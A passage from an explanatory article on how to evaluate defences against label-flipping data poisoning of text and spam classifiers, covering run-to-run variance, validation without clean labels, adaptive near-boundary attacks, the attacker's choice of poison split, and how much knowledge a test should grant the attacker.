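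A single run could make poisoning appear to improve accuracy. The best run on clean labels was 92.2% accurate, while the error rates of the best run with 10% of attack labels flipped imply an accuracy of 97.8%. A lucky starting point is a more likely explanation for the difference than a benefit from poisoning.

If results have a standard deviation of 8 points, a researcher would need nearly 60 runs of each attack to detect a three-point difference reliably. They can reduce that number by training the defended and undefended classifiers on the same poison from the same starting points, because some of the random variation then cancels out.

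### Tuning without clean data

Step 3 poisons the validation data because a defender with embedded poisoning would have poisoned validation data too. Ajmal and colleagues deliberately flipped labels in a pool of 2,000 examples before holding back 400 for validation, so they couldn't use clean labels to choose the best run. Miller and colleagues note that an attacker may also target the validation data specifically, to give the defender a false estimate of accuracy.

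Cleaning the validation set with the defence under test is circular, because a setting that removed every validation email the filter misclassified would make the filter score perfectly on the emails that remained.

The defender could instead use the poisoned labels as they are, which works for random poison but takes more data. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one would take about 220 correctly labelled emails, or about 2,600 with labels poisoned at the contamination rates of attack (2000, 4000). The larger set might still take less work, since nobody has to check its labels. But collecting more emails won't help if the attacker has concentrated the poison on one kind of email, such as invoices.

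Checking 220 emails by hand avoids this problem for ordinary mislabelling, and the defender can reuse the same emails to compare several settings. However, checking takes time, and the person doing it may overlook carefully crafted poison.

Borrowing settings from earlier research requires no labels, but the settings may not suit the new task. On clean newsgroup posts, the gradient-shaping settings that Li and colleagues borrowed reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 80.6% to 26.4%. Guessing among the five topics would have scored 20%.

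Researchers sometimes set a defence's expected share of poison to the true value, as Li and colleagues did with Sever. Running the defence again with half and double that value would show how much a wrong guess affects the results.

The joint mixture defence uses BIC to choose its number of components, so this choice doesn't need validation labels. However, BIC can only compare models of the same data, so the defender can't use it to choose features.

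A cautious defender could run the whole grid on similar public data and choose the setting with the best worst-case result. This may lower accuracy somewhat when there is no attack, as choosing ten neighbours over three did for handwritten digits. How well the chosen setting works depends on how closely the public data match the defender's own.

### Mislabelling examples near the boundary

Li and colleagues also tested their joint defence against an adaptive attack. The defence looks for examples that fit another class better than the class on their label, so the attacker mislabels examples that fit both classes about equally well.

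They used five newsgroup topics, with 800 training posts from each. They trained an SVM on these posts and found the 100 in each topic that were closest to its decision boundary. One version of the attack gave each of these posts a random wrong topic, and another gave it the topic that the SVM most often confused with the correct one. For comparison, they also mislabelled 100 randomly chosen posts per topic.

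The table shows the SVM's accuracy before and after cleaning, on all the test posts and on the 20% closest to a clean SVM's boundary.

| Posts mislabelled | Detection rate | False-removal rate | Accuracy on all posts | Accuracy on hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.4% | 1.5% | 73.4% → 90.5% | 69.0% → 84.8% |
| Near boundary, random wrong topic | 67.8% | 0.9% | 79.4% → 90.3% | 61.9% → 82.5% |
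| Near boundary, most confusable topic | 67.8% | 1.0% | 78.1% → 90.6% | 60.2% → 81.7% |

The defence missed about 161 of the 500 mislabelled posts in each adaptive attack, compared with 63 in the random one. Accuracy after cleaning was still near 90%, probably because false labels on ambiguous posts do less harm. Even before cleaning, the SVM was five or six points more accurate under the adaptive attacks than under the random one.

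The remaining damage was concentrated in the hardest posts, where accuracy after cleaning was two or three points lower than with random poison. The difference is only about five posts, so it could be due to chance. Li and colleagues don't report how well a clean SVM did on these posts, so it's impossible to say how much of the damage the defence repaired.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that the defence would work for a spam filter. The attacker mislabelled the same number of posts from every topic, and chose them using an SVM instead of the mixture models the defence relies on. With only two classes, the two adaptive versions would be the same attack, because each example has only one possible wrong label.

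### Letting the attacker choose the split

A stronger attacker would fit the same mixture models to a copy of the data, then look for emails that do the most damage without fitting the other class clearly better. They would also choose how to divide the poisoned emails between the two labels.

Koh and colleagues varied how the poison was split between the classes in two of their attacks on outlier filters. One attack tried seven splits, from all positive to all negative, and kept the most damaging. On the Enron emails it took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17%. The other attack added poison one example at a time, each time using the label that allowed the highest loss, so it didn't need to search over splits.

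The TREC results show why the split should depend on the defence. Suppose the attacker has 6,000 emails and can use only the three splits that Li and colleagues tested. The table gives the SVM's accuracy for each.

| Defence | (0, 6000) | (2000, 4000) | (4000, 2000) | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 71.4% | 71.1% | (4000, 2000) |
| Joint mixture | 93.3% | 90.0% | 87.3% | (4000, 2000) |
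| Nearest-neighbour voting | 77.5% | 84.2% | 83.7% | (0, 6000) |
| Gradient shaping | 63.1% | 81.6% | 77.1% | (0, 6000) |
| Clean-class mixture | 57.0% | 63.9% | 71.5% | (0, 6000) |

In a test of only the (4000, 2000) split, the joint defence would appear to beat nearest-neighbour voting by 3.6 points. If the attacker could choose the worst split for each defence, the gap would be 9.8 points. The joint defence might not keep that lead if the attacker could also put all the poison in the ham set.

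### How much should the attacker know?

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a test should give the attacker. Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the data and the defender's training procedure because they wanted to be robust even to attackers who might have this information. They warn that defences tested only against basic attacks "might give a false sense of security". Xu and colleagues argue that "security guarantees are inherently worst-case". Their attacker knows the training data and the model because they want to measure "the strongest possible threat from the defender's perspective".

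Miller and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge when the defender keeps the defence secret. An attacker can often learn to imitate a classifier by sending it inputs and observing its answers, but may have no such way to study a hidden detector. Probably only an insider would know every detail of both. They argue that organisations should deal with insiders by restricting access and monitoring suspicious behaviour, rather than rely on a detector to stop them. A defender can also switch randomly between several defences, so that even an insider couldn't predict which one will be used.

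This argument is mainly about attacks that alter inputs after training. In one test of such an attack on CIFAR-10, keeping the detector secret reduced the risk but left it considerable. At the most effective attack strength, about 13% of altered images fooled the classifier and escaped the detector when the attacker knew nothing about it, compared with about 25% when the attacker knew the detector.

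Keeping the defence secret may help less against two-class poisoning. Random mislabelling did the most damage to the clean-class defence, and an attacker could use it without knowing the defence existed. Testing every split therefore makes sense on either side of the argument.

Miller and colleagues also criticise how Koh and colleagues used the test set. The attacker designed the poison to cause errors on the same test emails that the researchers then used to measure the damage, so the measured error may be higher than the error on new mail. Koh and colleagues justify revealing the test set to the attacker by saying that an attacker who wants particular mistakes chooses the inputs and so knows them. That is a good reason in a targeted attack, but their experiments measured average error on ordinary test data.

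This objection is easy to meet without weakening the attacker much. Miller and colleagues suggest designing the poison to cause errors on the clean training data instead. Another option is to give the attacker half of the test set and measure the damage on the other half.

The value of knowing the defender's training procedure is easier to measure. Koh and colleagues tested attacks on the Enron emails in which the attacker guessed the procedure wrongly. When the defender used a tenth of the regularisation the attacker expected, the error caused by one attack against a distance-based filter fell below 10%, while another attack still caused an error of 22%. When the defender used a different loss function or a quicker training method, all three attacks remained effective against every filter except the one that removes high-loss examples. A defence that works only when the attacker guesses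 wrong may still be useful, but researchers should report its results for both wrong and correct guesses.
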